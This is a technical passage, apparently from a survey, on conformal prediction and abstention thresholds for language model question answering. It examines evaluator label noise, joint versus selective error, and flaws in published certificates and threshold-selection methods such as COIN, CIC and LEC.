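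The error can be much larger if responses vary in length. Suppose ten of the 50 responses have 80 claims each and the other 40 have five each, which again makes 1,000 claims. Every claim in a long response has a score of 1, and every claim in a short one has a score of 2. With α = 0.25, τ is the 751st smallest score, which is 1 because 800 of the claims are in long responses. If one new response in five is long, a claim picked from a new response passes only 20 percent of the time, instead of the intended 75 percent.

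The developer can solve both problems by reducing each response to one number. If the developer takes the highest claim score in each response, the 50 values are exchangeable, and a threshold computed from them limits how often a new response contains any claim scoring above it. Alternatively, the developer can pick one claim at random from each response, which gives a guarantee for a claim picked at random from a new response. In both cases n is 50, so the smallest usable α is 1/51, or about 0.02.

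For a chatbot, the exchangeable unit is usually a whole conversation, because a question such as "When did she die?" makes sense only after an earlier turn, and errors in one turn can affect the next. Similarly, several questions about one document may all be hard because the document is hard. *ConU* randomly splits each of its datasets into calibration and test parts, including CoQA, which consists of conversations about short passages. If the split is by question, shuffling makes the questions exchangeable, but many test questions will share a passage with a calibration question. The guarantee then applies to another question about the same collection of passages, but not to a user's question about a new one. To cover new passages, the developer has to keep all the questions about each passage together and treat the passage as the unit.

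### What the evaluator records

If the evaluator makes mistakes in the same way for every question, the lemma still applies, and a guarantee about the labels it records still holds. But a guarantee about whether the new answer is actually correct may not hold, because the calibration answers were judged by the evaluator and the new answer is being judged by the truth.

Evaluators make different kinds of mistakes. In both *ConU* and *COIN*, Wang and colleagues by default count an open-ended answer as correct if a small language model rates its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. A wrong answer can resemble the reference closely, for example if it differs only in a date. Xu and colleagues' evaluator passes answers that reach a hallucination detector's 0.8 cut-off and sends only the others to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The two models can therefore reverse the detector's rejection of a correct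 answer, but not its acceptance of a wrong one. If the detector passed 5 percent of wrong answers and the two models together passed 5 percent of the remaining wrong answers, the evaluator would pass 9.75 percent of wrong answers in total.

In *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) used human judgments of entailment, counting an answer as correct if the reference answer follows from it. If the reference answer is "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*", this rule accepts "Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* in 1913", although the date is a century late. Requiring entailment in both directions, one of the alternatives that COIN supports, would exclude this answer but also correct answers that add true details.

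A small rate of mistakes can noticeably change the results. Suppose that a system gives 50 answers and the evaluator judges 40 of them correct. It passes 10 percent of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. If c answers are truly correct, we expect

40 = c + 0.1 × (50 − c),

so c = 35/0.9, or about 38.9. The recorded error rate is 20 percent, but the true rate is about 22 percent. If the evaluator also rejected 10 percent of correct answers, the equation would be 40 = 0.9c + 0.1 × (50 − c). Then c would be 43.75 and the true error rate only 12.5 percent. The recorded number alone doesn't show whether the system is better or worse than it appears.

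The evaluator's error rates must also be measured on answers that the system gives, because wrong answers with low uncertainty scores may be more convincing than other wrong answers. If the evaluator passed 30 percent of these low-score wrong answers, only about 35.7 of the 50 answers would be correct. A developer who checks the evaluator by hand should therefore use a sample of the answers that the system gives.

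### Label noise and conformal guarantees

The same lenient evaluator can make true performance better than one guarantee and worse than another. Suppose first that a developer wants a threshold that retains 90 percent of correct answers, and sets it on answers the evaluator judged correct, 10 percent of which are actually wrong. If wrong answers tend to have higher scores, they raise the threshold. It might then retain 92 percent of the correct answers and 72 percent of the wrong ones, which averages to 90 percent (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.72), so retention of correct answers is higher than guaranteed.

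This depends on which wrong answers the evaluator passes. If they are all confident mistakes with scores below the threshold, they lower the threshold instead. It then lets through all of these wrong answers but only 88.9 percent of the correct ones (0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 1 is again 0.90), so true retention is below the target.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) studied how wrong labels affect standard conformal prediction. According to *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023), it showed that the standard methods are conservative under certain kinds of random label noise, so they still meet their coverage target. However, they often exceed it by too much, and the result doesn't guarantee coverage under other kinds of noise. The 2023 paper therefore develops methods that adapt to random label errors and return more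 informative sets.

Einbinder and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can bound error rates such as the joint error, is also robust to label noise. It is not robust in general, because a lenient evaluator records fewer errors than there are. If the evaluator marks only nine out of ten wrong answers as wrong, a recorded joint error of 0.09 corresponds to a true joint error of 0.10. The true error can therefore exceed 0.09 even when a guarantee limits the recorded error to 0.09 and the evaluator's mistakes are random.

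A developer who knows how often the labels are wrong may be able to correct for the errors. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for methods that adjust the threshold after each new labelled case. Its correction removes the coverage gap caused by label noise, but it requires the noise to be uniform and its rate to be known. The lenient evaluator's errors are not uniform, because it accepts some wrong answers but never rejects correct ones.

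### Bounding the errors in entailment labels

Lee and colleagues account for label errors by measuring them. Human entailment labels are expensive, so they had people label only some of the answers and used an entailment model to label the rest. They wanted to bound the selective error, the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system answered. (They call this a false discovery rate.) Their method starts from an identity about the answers that the system gives:

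P(wrong) = P(marked wrong) + P(wrong but marked correct) − P(correct but marked wrong).

In the example with 50 answers, the evaluator marks 10 as wrong, passes about 1.1 wrong answers and rejects no correct ones. The identity gives (10 + 1.1 − 0)/50, or about 22 percent, as before.

The method bounds each term separately:

1. It uses the human labels to choose a cut-off for the entailment model, so that the probability of "wrong but marked correct" is below a chosen limit with high confidence.
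2. It uses the human labels again to find a lower bound on "correct but marked wrong".
3. It counts how often the entailment model marks the remaining answers as wrong, and from this derives an upper bound on "marked wrong".

If the bounds were 0.04, 0.01 and 0.15, in that order, the selective error would be at most 0.15 + 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.18. Each bound has a small probability of failing, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities. If each were 0.005, the combined bound would hold with probability at least 0.985. The full method then averages this bound with one for the answers that people labelled.

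Lee and colleagues also use the calibration data to choose the limit in the first step. They try five candidates and keep the one that gives the lowest bound. To account for this selection, they allow each candidate only a fifth of the total failure probability. When there are few candidates, this correction can replace a separate data split.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a target of at most 25 percent selective error at 98 percent confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73 percent of the test questions, and 16 percent of its answers were wrong. A version of the method that used only human labels answered 75 percent but needed a third more of those labels. For the weaker Alpaca-7B, the method allowed answers to only 32 percent of questions, and 7 percent of those answers were wrong. Because this error is far below the target, they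 acknowledge that a tighter bound may be necessary. When they instead judged answers by exact match with the reference, their algorithm could not certify the target for either model.

The method treats human labels as correct, so it accounts for the entailment model's mistakes but not the labellers'. It also requires i.i.d. questions, because its bounds use the binomial distribution, which assumes independent outcomes with the same probability.

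## Four probabilities that a threshold can control

A threshold on an uncertainty score determines how often the system answers and how many of its correct and wrong answers reach the user. Four probabilities describe these effects, and a guarantee for one can leave the others almost unrestricted. Rank arguments give finite-sample guarantees for participation, retention and joint error, but not for selective error, which is usually what matters most to someone who has just received an answer.

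### One table of 99 answers

Suppose a calibration set has 99 questions and the threshold τ is the 50th smallest score. The model answered 60 questions correctly, and 40 of those answers have scores at or below τ.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (U ≤ τ) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Withheld (U > τ) | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| Total | 60 | 39 | 99 |

The four probabilities use different parts of this table:

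| Name | Definition | Fraction in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | P(U ≤ τ) | 50/99, or 0.505 |
| Retention | P(U ≤ τ), given J = 1 | 40/60, or 0.667 |
| Joint error | P(U ≤ τ and J = 0) | 10/99, or 0.101 |
| Selective error | P(J = 0), given U ≤ τ | 10/50, or 0.200 |

The fractions describe one calibration set, so they only estimate the probabilities for a new question.

Other names for these probabilities are common, and "coverage" can mean three different things. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses "coverage" for participation and "selective risk" for selective error. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* uses "prompt-level coverage" for retention. In standard conformal prediction, "coverage" is the probability that a set of answers contains the right one.

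Joint error equals participation multiplied by selective error. In the table, this is 0.505 × 0.2 = 0.101. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* uses this relation to sort questions into three categories. If participation is π and selective error is R, a question is withheld with probability 1 − π, answered correctly with probability π(1 − R), and answered wrongly with probability πR.

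### A low joint error with a high selective error

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 200 of them and gets 50 of those wrong. Its joint error is 5 percent, because 50 of the 1,000 questions led to a wrong answer. Its selective error is 25 percent, because 50 of the 200 answers were wrong. A system can always reduce its joint error by answering less often, and one that never answers has a joint error of zero.

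Measurements on real models show the same gap. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports the error rates of two models, Qwen and Jais, when they answer only the 20 percent of questions on which they are most confident. Multiplying these selective errors by 0.2 gives the joint errors:

| Model and language | Error rate without abstention | Selective error | Joint error |
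|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.439 | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.570 | 0.354 | 0.071 |
| Jais, English | 0.631 | 0.448 | 0.090 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.692 | 0.543 | 0.109 |

Jais would meet a joint error target of 10 percent in English, although almost half of the answers it gave were wrong.

The joint error is at most α if the threshold is just below the k-th smallest score among the wrong calibration answers, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If the new answer is wrong and the system accepts it, its score must be among the k lowest scores of all the wrong answers, including the new one. At most k of the n + 1 questions have wrong answers with scores this low, and each question is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new answer is wrong and accepted is at most k/(n + 1). For n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 5, and the system accepts four of the wrong calibration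 answers.

Conformal risk control gives this kind of guarantee for any bounded loss that can only grow as the threshold rises. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* applies it to database queries with a joint error target of 10 percent and counts abstentions as zero loss. The guarantee covers errors as the evaluator records them. When two experts judged the queries instead, the joint error was 20.0 percent for one model and 17.2 percent for another.

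Xu and colleagues argue that selective error is more useful than joint error because anyone can see whether the system has answered. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026), which deals with systems that choose which sources of data to consult, bounds selective error by dividing a bound on joint error by the rate of answering. If a system answers at least 20 percent of questions, a joint error of at most 2 percent ensures a selective error of at most 10 percent. But the division requires a lower limit on participation under the same threshold. The participation guarantee doesn't provide one, because it applies to a threshold at a fixed rank among all the calibration scores, while the threshold for joint error depends on where the wrong answers fall among those scores.

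### The retention guarantee

A developer who wants to avoid withholding correct answers can apply the quantile rule to correct calibration answers only. Let c be the number of these answers, and let 1 − γ be the retention target, fixed in advance. The threshold is

τ = the ⌈(1 − γ)(c + 1)⌉-th smallest score among the c correct calibration answers,

or infinity if c is too small for that rank to exist. The guarantee is

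P(Uₙ₊₁ ≤ τ | Jₙ₊₁ = 1) ≥ 1 − γ.

The transfer lemma shows that the uncertainty-correctness pairs are exchangeable, so the rank argument applies within the correct answers, as it did in the example with three questions. If the new answer is correct, its score is at or below the k-th smallest of the c correct calibration scores with probability at least k/(c + 1), and the rule sets k so that k/(c + 1) is at least 1 − γ. The bound holds for every list of labels in which the new answer is correct, so it also holds on average over these lists.

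With the 60 correct answers in the table and a target of 90 percent, (1 − γ)(c + 1) is 54.9, so τ is the 55th smallest correct score. Without ties, retention is 55/61, or 0.902. The relevant sample size is c, not n. A finite threshold for 90 percent retention requires at least nine correct answers, and a weak model may need many calibration questions to produce them.

A threshold can have both high retention and high selective error. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly and its uncertainty score is unrelated to correctness. A threshold with 90 percent retention will let through about 180 correct answers and 720 wrong ones, for a selective error of 80 percent.

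The main theorem for accepting questions in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* is a retention guarantee. Its score, ACSE, starts from the entropy of the meanings of ten sampled answers and increases if the most common meaning has weak support. The abstract describes the guarantee as a bound on the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem doesn't provide that bound, as the example of the worthless score shows.

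Two details also keep the theorem from being exact. First, the threshold is the plain (1 − α)-quantile of the correct calibration scores, without the "+ 1". With 60 correct answers and α = 0.1, this is the 54th smallest score, and retention is 54/61, or 0.885, instead of 0.9. The shortfall is always less than 1/(c + 1), so it is negligible in the paper's experiments if several hundred of the 1,200 calibration answers were correct. Second, the score uses two constants computed from the calibration questions, a median cluster size and a quantile of the unadjusted scores. These constants leave out the new question, so the scores need not be exchangeable, though the paper calls the constants harmless because they don't depend on the labels. Adding one question to 1,200 would barely move a median, so this effect should be small too.

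The experimental results can't be taken as a test of the theorem. For α of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the measured selective error was 0.044, 0.088 and 0.178, in each case just below α, and the system accepted 55.4, 75.8 and 89.4 percent of questions. Under the theorem's rule, a larger α gives a lower quantile and therefore a lower threshold, so acceptance should fall as α rises. Either the experiments used a different rule or the score changed with α.

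### When filtering by correctness is sound

Calibration for the retention guarantee discards every wrong answer because the guarantee concerns only correct ones. Vellore and Jha warn against filtering by correctness because their guarantee has to cover every new text, and a filtered calibration set has no examples of the difficult ones. Suppose that the model is right about 70 percent of texts, and that someone sets the threshold to cover 90 percent of those. If the true labels of the other texts all have scores above the threshold, the returned label sets will contain the true label only 63 percent of the time.

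The retention guarantee covers only new answers that are correct, so it still holds when wrong answers are left out of the calibration set. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves a more general result. Selecting cases can disrupt exchangeability between the calibration cases and the new one, but if the selection rule treats all n + 1 cases symmetrically, the selected cases are exchangeable given which ones were selected. Keeping only the correct answers is such a rule, provided that it also applies to the new answer, which conditioning on Jₙ₊₁ = 1 ensures.

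Vellore and Jha use the same principle in a class-conditional version of their method, which sets the threshold for each label using only calibration texts with that label. The guarantee is then conditional on the label. They also discard misclassified texts from the training data they use as reference points for the score. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because those texts are not in the calibration set.

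Statisticians call calibration within groups *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) credits it to Vovk and colleagues. It is useful when one group is rare. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) sets separate thresholds for passport-style photographs that comply with the rules and those that violate them, so that the more common compliant photographs don't dominate the result. The system can try both labels on a photograph and compare each with its own threshold. An abstaining language model can't do the equivalent, because it has one answer whose correctness is unknown. It has to apply the threshold for correct answers to every answer.

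### The certificate of Xu and colleagues

A user who sees an answer wants to know the probability that it is correct, which is one minus the selective error. Retention has the condition the other way round, since it is the probability of acceptance given a correct answer. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(J = 1 | U ≤ τ) = P(U ≤ τ | J = 1) · P(J = 1) / P(U ≤ τ).

Xu and colleagues bound or estimate each factor on the right:

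1. They choose α and set τ by the quantile rule on all n calibration scores. Participation is then below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), if there are no ties.
2. They take the scores of the c correct calibration answers and find the highest retention level whose quantile is still at or below τ. They call this level 1 − β. If a of the correct answers have scores at or below τ, then 1 − β = a/(c + 1).
3. They set P(J = 1) equal to c/n, citing exchangeability.

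The resulting certificate is

P(J = 1 | U ≤ τ) ≥ [(1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))] · (c/n).

In the table of 99 answers, α = 0.5 makes τ the 50th smallest score. Since a is 40, 1 − β is 40/61, or 0.656. The certificate is (0.656/0.51) × (60/99), or about 0.78. The observed fraction of correct answers among those accepted is 40/50, or 0.80.

The bound on participation is sound, but the other two steps are not. (This check of the certificate is original analysis, not a published result.) Exchangeability makes every calibration answer as likely to be correct as the new one, so P(J = 1) equals the expected value of c/n, but the observed c/n can differ from it. With 99 independent questions and a true accuracy of 0.6, the standard deviation of c/n is about 0.05. If the questions are exchangeable but dependent, a larger calibration set may not bring c/n closer to P(J = 1). In the earlier example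 where a hidden coin toss sets the difficulty of every question, P(J = 1) is 0.7, but c/n approaches either 0.9 or 0.5 as the calibration set grows.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) also uses the model's overall error rate to calculate how often a system must abstain to meet a selective-error target. It estimates this rate by taking the observed rate and subtracting a margin, √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ/2 is the probability that the margin is too small. With 99 independent questions and δ/2 = 0.05, the margin is about 0.12. Subtracting the same margin would reduce c/n from 0.61 to 0.48 and the certificate from 0.78 to 0.62.

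The retention guarantee requires a level fixed in advance, but β depends on the scores, because Xu and colleagues fix τ first and then compute the level from the data. Suppose that the uncertainty score is worthless and τ accepts half of all new answers, whether or not they are correct. True retention is then 0.5. With 60 correct calibration answers, a/61 is above 0.5 whenever the threshold accepts 31 or more of them, which happens for nearly half of all calibration sets. In those cases, 1 − β is not a lower bound on retention.

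Together, the steps produce something very close to the observed fraction. Let m be the rank used for τ. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, it equals m, and the certificate simplifies to

[a/(m + 1)] · [c(n + 1) / ((c + 1)n)].

In the table, this is 40/51 multiplied by 0.993. The certificate is the observed fraction a/m with one added to the denominator and a further small reduction, so it makes no real allowance for sampling error. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) calls a rule that only compares the observed error rate with the target "naive" and notes that it has no guarantee.

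In a simple case, the certificate is too high for 38 percent of calibration sets. Suppose each answer is correct with probability 0.75, independently of everything else, including its score. An accepted answer is then also correct with probability 0.75. With n = 99 and α = 0.5, the certificate exceeds 0.75 whenever at least 39 of the 50 accepted calibration answers are correct, which has probability 0.38 under the binomial distribution.

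### What exchangeability does give

Exchangeability does determine the probability that an accepted answer is correct, but as an average over calibration sets. Suppose that there are no ties and that τ is the m-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with m fixed in advance. Then

P(Jₙ₊₁ = 1 | Uₙ₊₁ ≤ τ) equals the expected fraction of correct answers among the m questions with the lowest scores out of all n + 1.

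This derivation is also original analysis:

1. The system accepts the new answer exactly when its score is among the m lowest of all n + 1 scores. The probability of this is m/(n + 1).
2. Consider the n + 1 uncertainty-correctness pairs without their order. By exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to belong to the new question.
3. Let A be the number of correct answers among the m lowest scores. Given the unordered pairs, the new answer is both accepted and correct with probability A/(n + 1). On average, this is E[A]/(n + 1).
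4. Dividing by m/(n + 1) gives E[A]/m.

For example, suppose four questions have scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their answers are correct, wrong, correct and wrong, respectively. We shuffle the questions, use three for calibration and set τ at the second-smallest calibration score. The system accepts the answer to the fourth if its score is 1 or 2. The two scores are equally likely, so an accepted answer is correct with probability 1/2, which is also the fraction correct among the two lowest scores.

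The result is an identity about an expectation, not a bound that a developer can compute from one calibration set. Computing A requires the new question's label, which is unknown, and one calibration set does not determine an expectation. The developer can observe only a, the number of correct answers among the m lowest calibration scores. In the example, a/m is 1 if the question with score 2 is the new one and 1/2 otherwise. Its average is 0.625, higher than the true probability of 0.5.

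In general, removing the new question has one of two effects on the list of the m lowest scores. If the new score is not on the list, nothing changes. If it is, the score at rank m + 1 takes its place. Averaging over which question is new gives

E[a]/m = [n/(n + 1)] · E[A]/m + [1/(n + 1)] · P(the answer at rank m + 1 is correct).

The average of a/m is therefore within 1/(n + 1) of the true probability, or within 0.01 when n is 99. Since the certificate of Xu and colleagues is never higher than a/m, its average exceeds the true probability by at most 1/(n + 1). The certificate is a reasonable and usually slightly cautious estimate, but for a particular calibration set it can be well above the true probability.

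To turn the estimate into a bound, we need to know how much it varies between calibration sets, and exchangeability alone doesn't determine that. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) shows that if the pairs are i.i.d. and τ is the m-th score, then given τ, the number of errors among the other m − 1 accepted answers is binomial, with the true selective error as the probability of each error. With 49 answers and a selective error of 0.2, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 0.06. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) also assumes i.i.d. data for its finite-sample bound on accuracy among answered questions, and extends the result only partly to exchangeable sequences.

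The identity also requires a rank fixed without looking at the labels. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes thresholds that do depend on them. It defines selective error as the expected number of accepted errors divided by the expected number of acceptances, with both averaged over the calibration set and the new question, as in the identity. An earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), picks the largest threshold at which the number of accepted calibration errors, plus one, is at most α times the number of accepted answers. The paper constructs an example with i.i.d. data in which LEC exceeds its target.

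Three questions in random order are enough to show the problem for exchangeable data. Let the scores be 1, 2 and 3, and let only the answer with score 2 be wrong. Two questions are for calibration, and the target for selective error is 50 percent. LEC needs two correct calibration answers to accept anything, because even with no errors, (0 + 1) must be at most 0.5 times the number of calibration answers accepted. Both calibration answers are correct only when the wrong answer is the new one. The threshold is then 3, so the system accepts the wrong answer. In the other cases the system abstains, so every answer it gives is wrong.

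The proof in *SCOPE* (2026), which uses language models to judge pairs of answers, has the same flaw as LEC's. It treats the new question as interchangeable with the calibration questions at the chosen threshold. But the threshold depends on the calibration labels and not on the new question's label, so swapping the new question with a calibration question can change the threshold. A fixed rank avoids this problem because acceptance depends only on the new score's position among all n + 1 scores.

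### The experiments of Xu and colleagues

Most of Xu and colleagues' experiments compare uncertainty scores and don't depend on the certificate. They used three small models (Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct) and six datasets. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA have open-ended questions, Simple Questions Wiki and SciQ have questions with short factual answers, and GSM8K and CommonsenseQA test reasoning. For each score, they repeated the abstention procedure 1,000 times, each time randomly splitting the questions into calibration and test sets.

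Their own score measures how strongly the model's stored knowledge influences each token. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture these models use, has a component called an MLP, which researchers believe holds much of the factual knowledge. The method measures how much the MLPs contribute to the model's internal representation, how far they rotate it, and whether the result points in a direction typical of correct answers. A trained model uses these measurements to adjust the confidence in each token, and the perplexity formula then combines the adjusted values into one score for the answer.

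With this score, 75.0 percent of accepted answers were correct on average, the highest of the methods compared. For Gemma, it gave the highest accuracy among accepted answers at participation rates from 10 to 90 percent, and the two LLaMA models showed the same pattern. The methods differed less at high participation, where abstention removes few answers and accuracy approaches that of the model without abstention.

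The 75.0 percent is a measured average over very different tasks, not a guaranteed level. Xu and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly equals the model's accuracy when the score is no better than chance. On this basis, Gemma's accuracy without abstention was about 36 percent on TruthfulQA and 83 percent on SciQ. A user could therefore see a level well above or below the average, depending on the kind of question.

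AUROC gives a clearer comparison because it doesn't depend on participation. The proposed score's AUROC ranged from 0.68, for LLaMA-3-8B on GSM8K, to 0.88, for LLaMA-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. Its advantage over the eight other scores was largest on TruthfulQA, where it reached 0.86 for Gemma and the best alternative reached 0.70. Elsewhere the advantage was sometimes small or absent. On CommonsenseQA with Gemma, the proposed score had 0.72 and perplexity 0.71, and on Natural Questions with LLaMA-3.2-3B, it tied with SAR at 0.77. Training the other scores in the same way often made them worse, so the training step alone doesn't explain the advantage.

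Xu and colleagues also checked the certificate directly, using perplexity scores for Gemma on Simple Questions Wiki. The fraction of accepted answers that were correct stayed above the certified level for a wide range of thresholds. This is expected if the plotted values are averages over the random re-splits, because the certificate is normally just below the observed fraction, which is nearly right on average. Testing the certificate as a bound would require counting how many individual calibration sets gave a value above the true probability.

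## Methods that bound the error among accepted answers

Exchangeability alone is enough to bound the joint error, but it bounds the selective error only on average over calibration sets. A method meant to limit errors among accepted answers must therefore assume more about the data, give a weaker guarantee, or control a related quantity such as the false discovery rate of a batch.

### Conformal risk control

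Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from the probability of a mistake to the average of any bounded loss. A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome is for one question at a given threshold. For joint error, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if the answer is correct or withheld. When no loss can exceed 1, the algorithm is:

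1. For each candidate threshold, add up the losses on the n calibration questions.
2. Add 1 for the new question, whose loss is unknown but cannot be higher than 1.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which this total, divided by n + 1, is at most α.

The expected loss on the new question is then at most α, averaged over the calibration set and the new question. Besides exchangeability, the method requires a loss that never falls as the threshold rises. Joint error meets this condition because raising the threshold can add wrong answers to the accepted set but can't remove any.

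For joint error, this is the rule given earlier, which accepts at most four wrong calibration answers when n = 99 and α = 0.05. The same algorithm works for graded losses. If a developer counts a dangerous error as 1 and a minor one as 0.2, the rule allows four dangerous errors or 20 minor ones. If the developer instead assigns a loss of 1 to every withheld answer, the loss falls as the threshold rises. The developer then takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which gives the quantile rule for participation.

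The proof compares τ with a threshold that nobody can compute:

1. Let τ* be the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions, including the new one, is at most α.
2. τ* is at least as high as τ, because the algorithm assumed the worst possible loss for the new question.
3. The loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the new question's loss at τ is at most its loss at τ*.
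4. τ* doesn't depend on which question is new. By exchangeability, the new question's expected loss at τ* equals the expected average over all n + 1 questions, which is at most α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the expected loss is close to the limit α. If the questions are i.i.d., the scores have no ties, and the model makes enough errors to reach the limit, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), or 0.03 in the example.

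Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied conformal risk control to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Their system samples several answers to a question, uses the model to rate how similar they are, and abstains when they agree too little. An abstention counts as zero loss, so the guarantee limits the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong.

### Clopper–Pearson bounds

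COIN, the method of Wang and colleagues, aims at selective error directly. Suppose that the questions are i.i.d. and that someone fixes the threshold without looking at the calibration data. If the system accepts m calibration answers, the number of wrong ones among them has a binomial distribution, and the selective error is the probability that each is wrong. When w of them are wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the value of R that solves

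P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) = δ.

If the true selective error were above the bound, a result as good as the observed one would have probability less than δ. The bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ over draws of the calibration set.

Take the earlier calibration set with ten errors among 50 accepted answers. The observed error rate is 0.20, and the 95 percent bound is 0.316. COIN can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which has a simple formula but gives a looser bound:

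0.20 + √(log(1/0.05) / (2 × 50)) = 0.373.

The Clopper–Pearson bound can certify a selective error of 20 percent from 50 accepted answers only if at most five of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 10 percent.

### Choosing a threshold without undoing the bound

The bound holds for one fixed threshold, but a developer wants to try many and keep the highest that passes. Each extra attempt is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Suppose the target error is 15 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the score is worthless, so that the selective error is just above 15 percent at every threshold. A threshold that accepts the 19 calibration answers with the lowest scores passes only if none of them is wrong, which has a probability of about 0.046. A threshold that accepts 30 passes with at most one error, which has a probability of about 0.048. The probability that at least one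 of the two passes is about 0.071, which exceeds the permitted 0.05.

Wang and colleagues choose the threshold by the formula

τ = the largest t such that the bound is at most α at every threshold up to t.

They justify this on the grounds that selective error typically rises with the threshold, but they don't prove that it does. Confidently wrong answers can reverse the pattern. For example, if the popular misconceptions a model repeats have the lowest uncertainty scores, selective error starts high and falls as the threshold rises.

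A more basic problem is that the formula, read literally, rejects every threshold at a 15 percent target unless at least 19 calibration answers tie for the lowest score. If it rejects every threshold, the system never answers. The lowest threshold that accepts anything usually accepts a single answer, and the bound for one answer is at least 0.95, even if that answer is correct. With no errors among m answers, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is 0.153 for m = 18 and 0.146 for m = 19, so no threshold that accepts fewer than 19 calibration answers can pass.

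Wang and colleagues also describe their procedure more simply, as taking the largest threshold whose bound is within the target. That version does give answers, but trying many thresholds creates repeated opportunities for a bound to fall within the target by chance. Assuming that selective error never falls as the threshold rises doesn't fix this, because the worthless score above satisfies the assumption and still passes too often.

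*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general framework for choosing settings with statistical tests, offers a repair called fixed-sequence testing:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds in order, starting with one that should accept a reasonable number of answers.
2. Compute the bound at the first threshold, using the full δ. If it is at most α, go on to the next.
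3. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If the first one fails, abstain from every question.

This works because the procedure can't end at a threshold whose selective error is above α without passing the first such threshold on the list, and it passes that one with probability at most δ. The argument doesn't require selective error to rise with the threshold. If the error rises above α and later falls, the procedure may stop too early and accept fewer answers than it could, but the guarantee still holds.

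Suppose a developer lists four thresholds in advance, again with a 15 percent target and 95 percent confidence:

| Threshold | Accepted answers | Errors | Most errors that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.4 | 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 80 | 8 | 6 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 8 | 8 |

Fixed-sequence testing stops at 1.6 and uses 1.4. A search for the largest passing threshold would choose 1.8, despite the failure at 1.6.

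*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* proves a guarantee for a different repair. Its method, CIC, fixes K thresholds in advance and tests each with δ/K instead of δ, as Lee and colleagues do for their five candidates. With the four thresholds above, each test allows a failure probability of 0.0125, and only 1.2 passes.

The algorithm printed for CIC departs from this theorem. It tries every calibration score as a threshold, uses the full δ each time, and keeps the last one that passes. The paper defends this as fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure. Some of its results look like thresholds that passed by chance. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, with a 5 percent target, the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5 percent.

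### What the binomial bounds assume

COIN assumes i.i.d. questions because its bound uses the binomial distribution. The CIC paper claims that exchangeability is enough, but its proof treats the pairs as i.i.d.

Exchangeability alone doesn't ensure that a 95 percent upper bound on the selective error holds for at least 95 percent of calibration sets. Suppose that a hidden event with probability 0.2 makes every answer wrong, and that otherwise every answer is correct. The pairs are exchangeable, and the selective error is 0.2. With probability 0.8, a calibration set with 50 accepted answers contains no errors, which gives a bound of 0.058. The bound is therefore below the selective error for 80 percent of calibration sets, instead of at most 5 percent.

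Part of the guarantee still holds for an infinite exchangeable sequence, because de Finetti's theorem implies that the bound holds for whichever i.i.d. source produced the data. In the example, the next answer after 50 correct ones is certain to be correct too, so the bound holds for the possibility that occurred, although it fails for the error rate averaged over both possibilities.

Questions from a shuffled benchmark are drawn without replacement, so they aren't independent, but Hoeffding showed in 1963 that his inequality also holds for such draws. For a threshold fixed in advance, the Hoeffding version therefore bounds the error rate among all benchmark questions the system would answer. For other finite exchangeable lists, exchangeability gives only the average described in the previous section.

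### Linear expectation constraints

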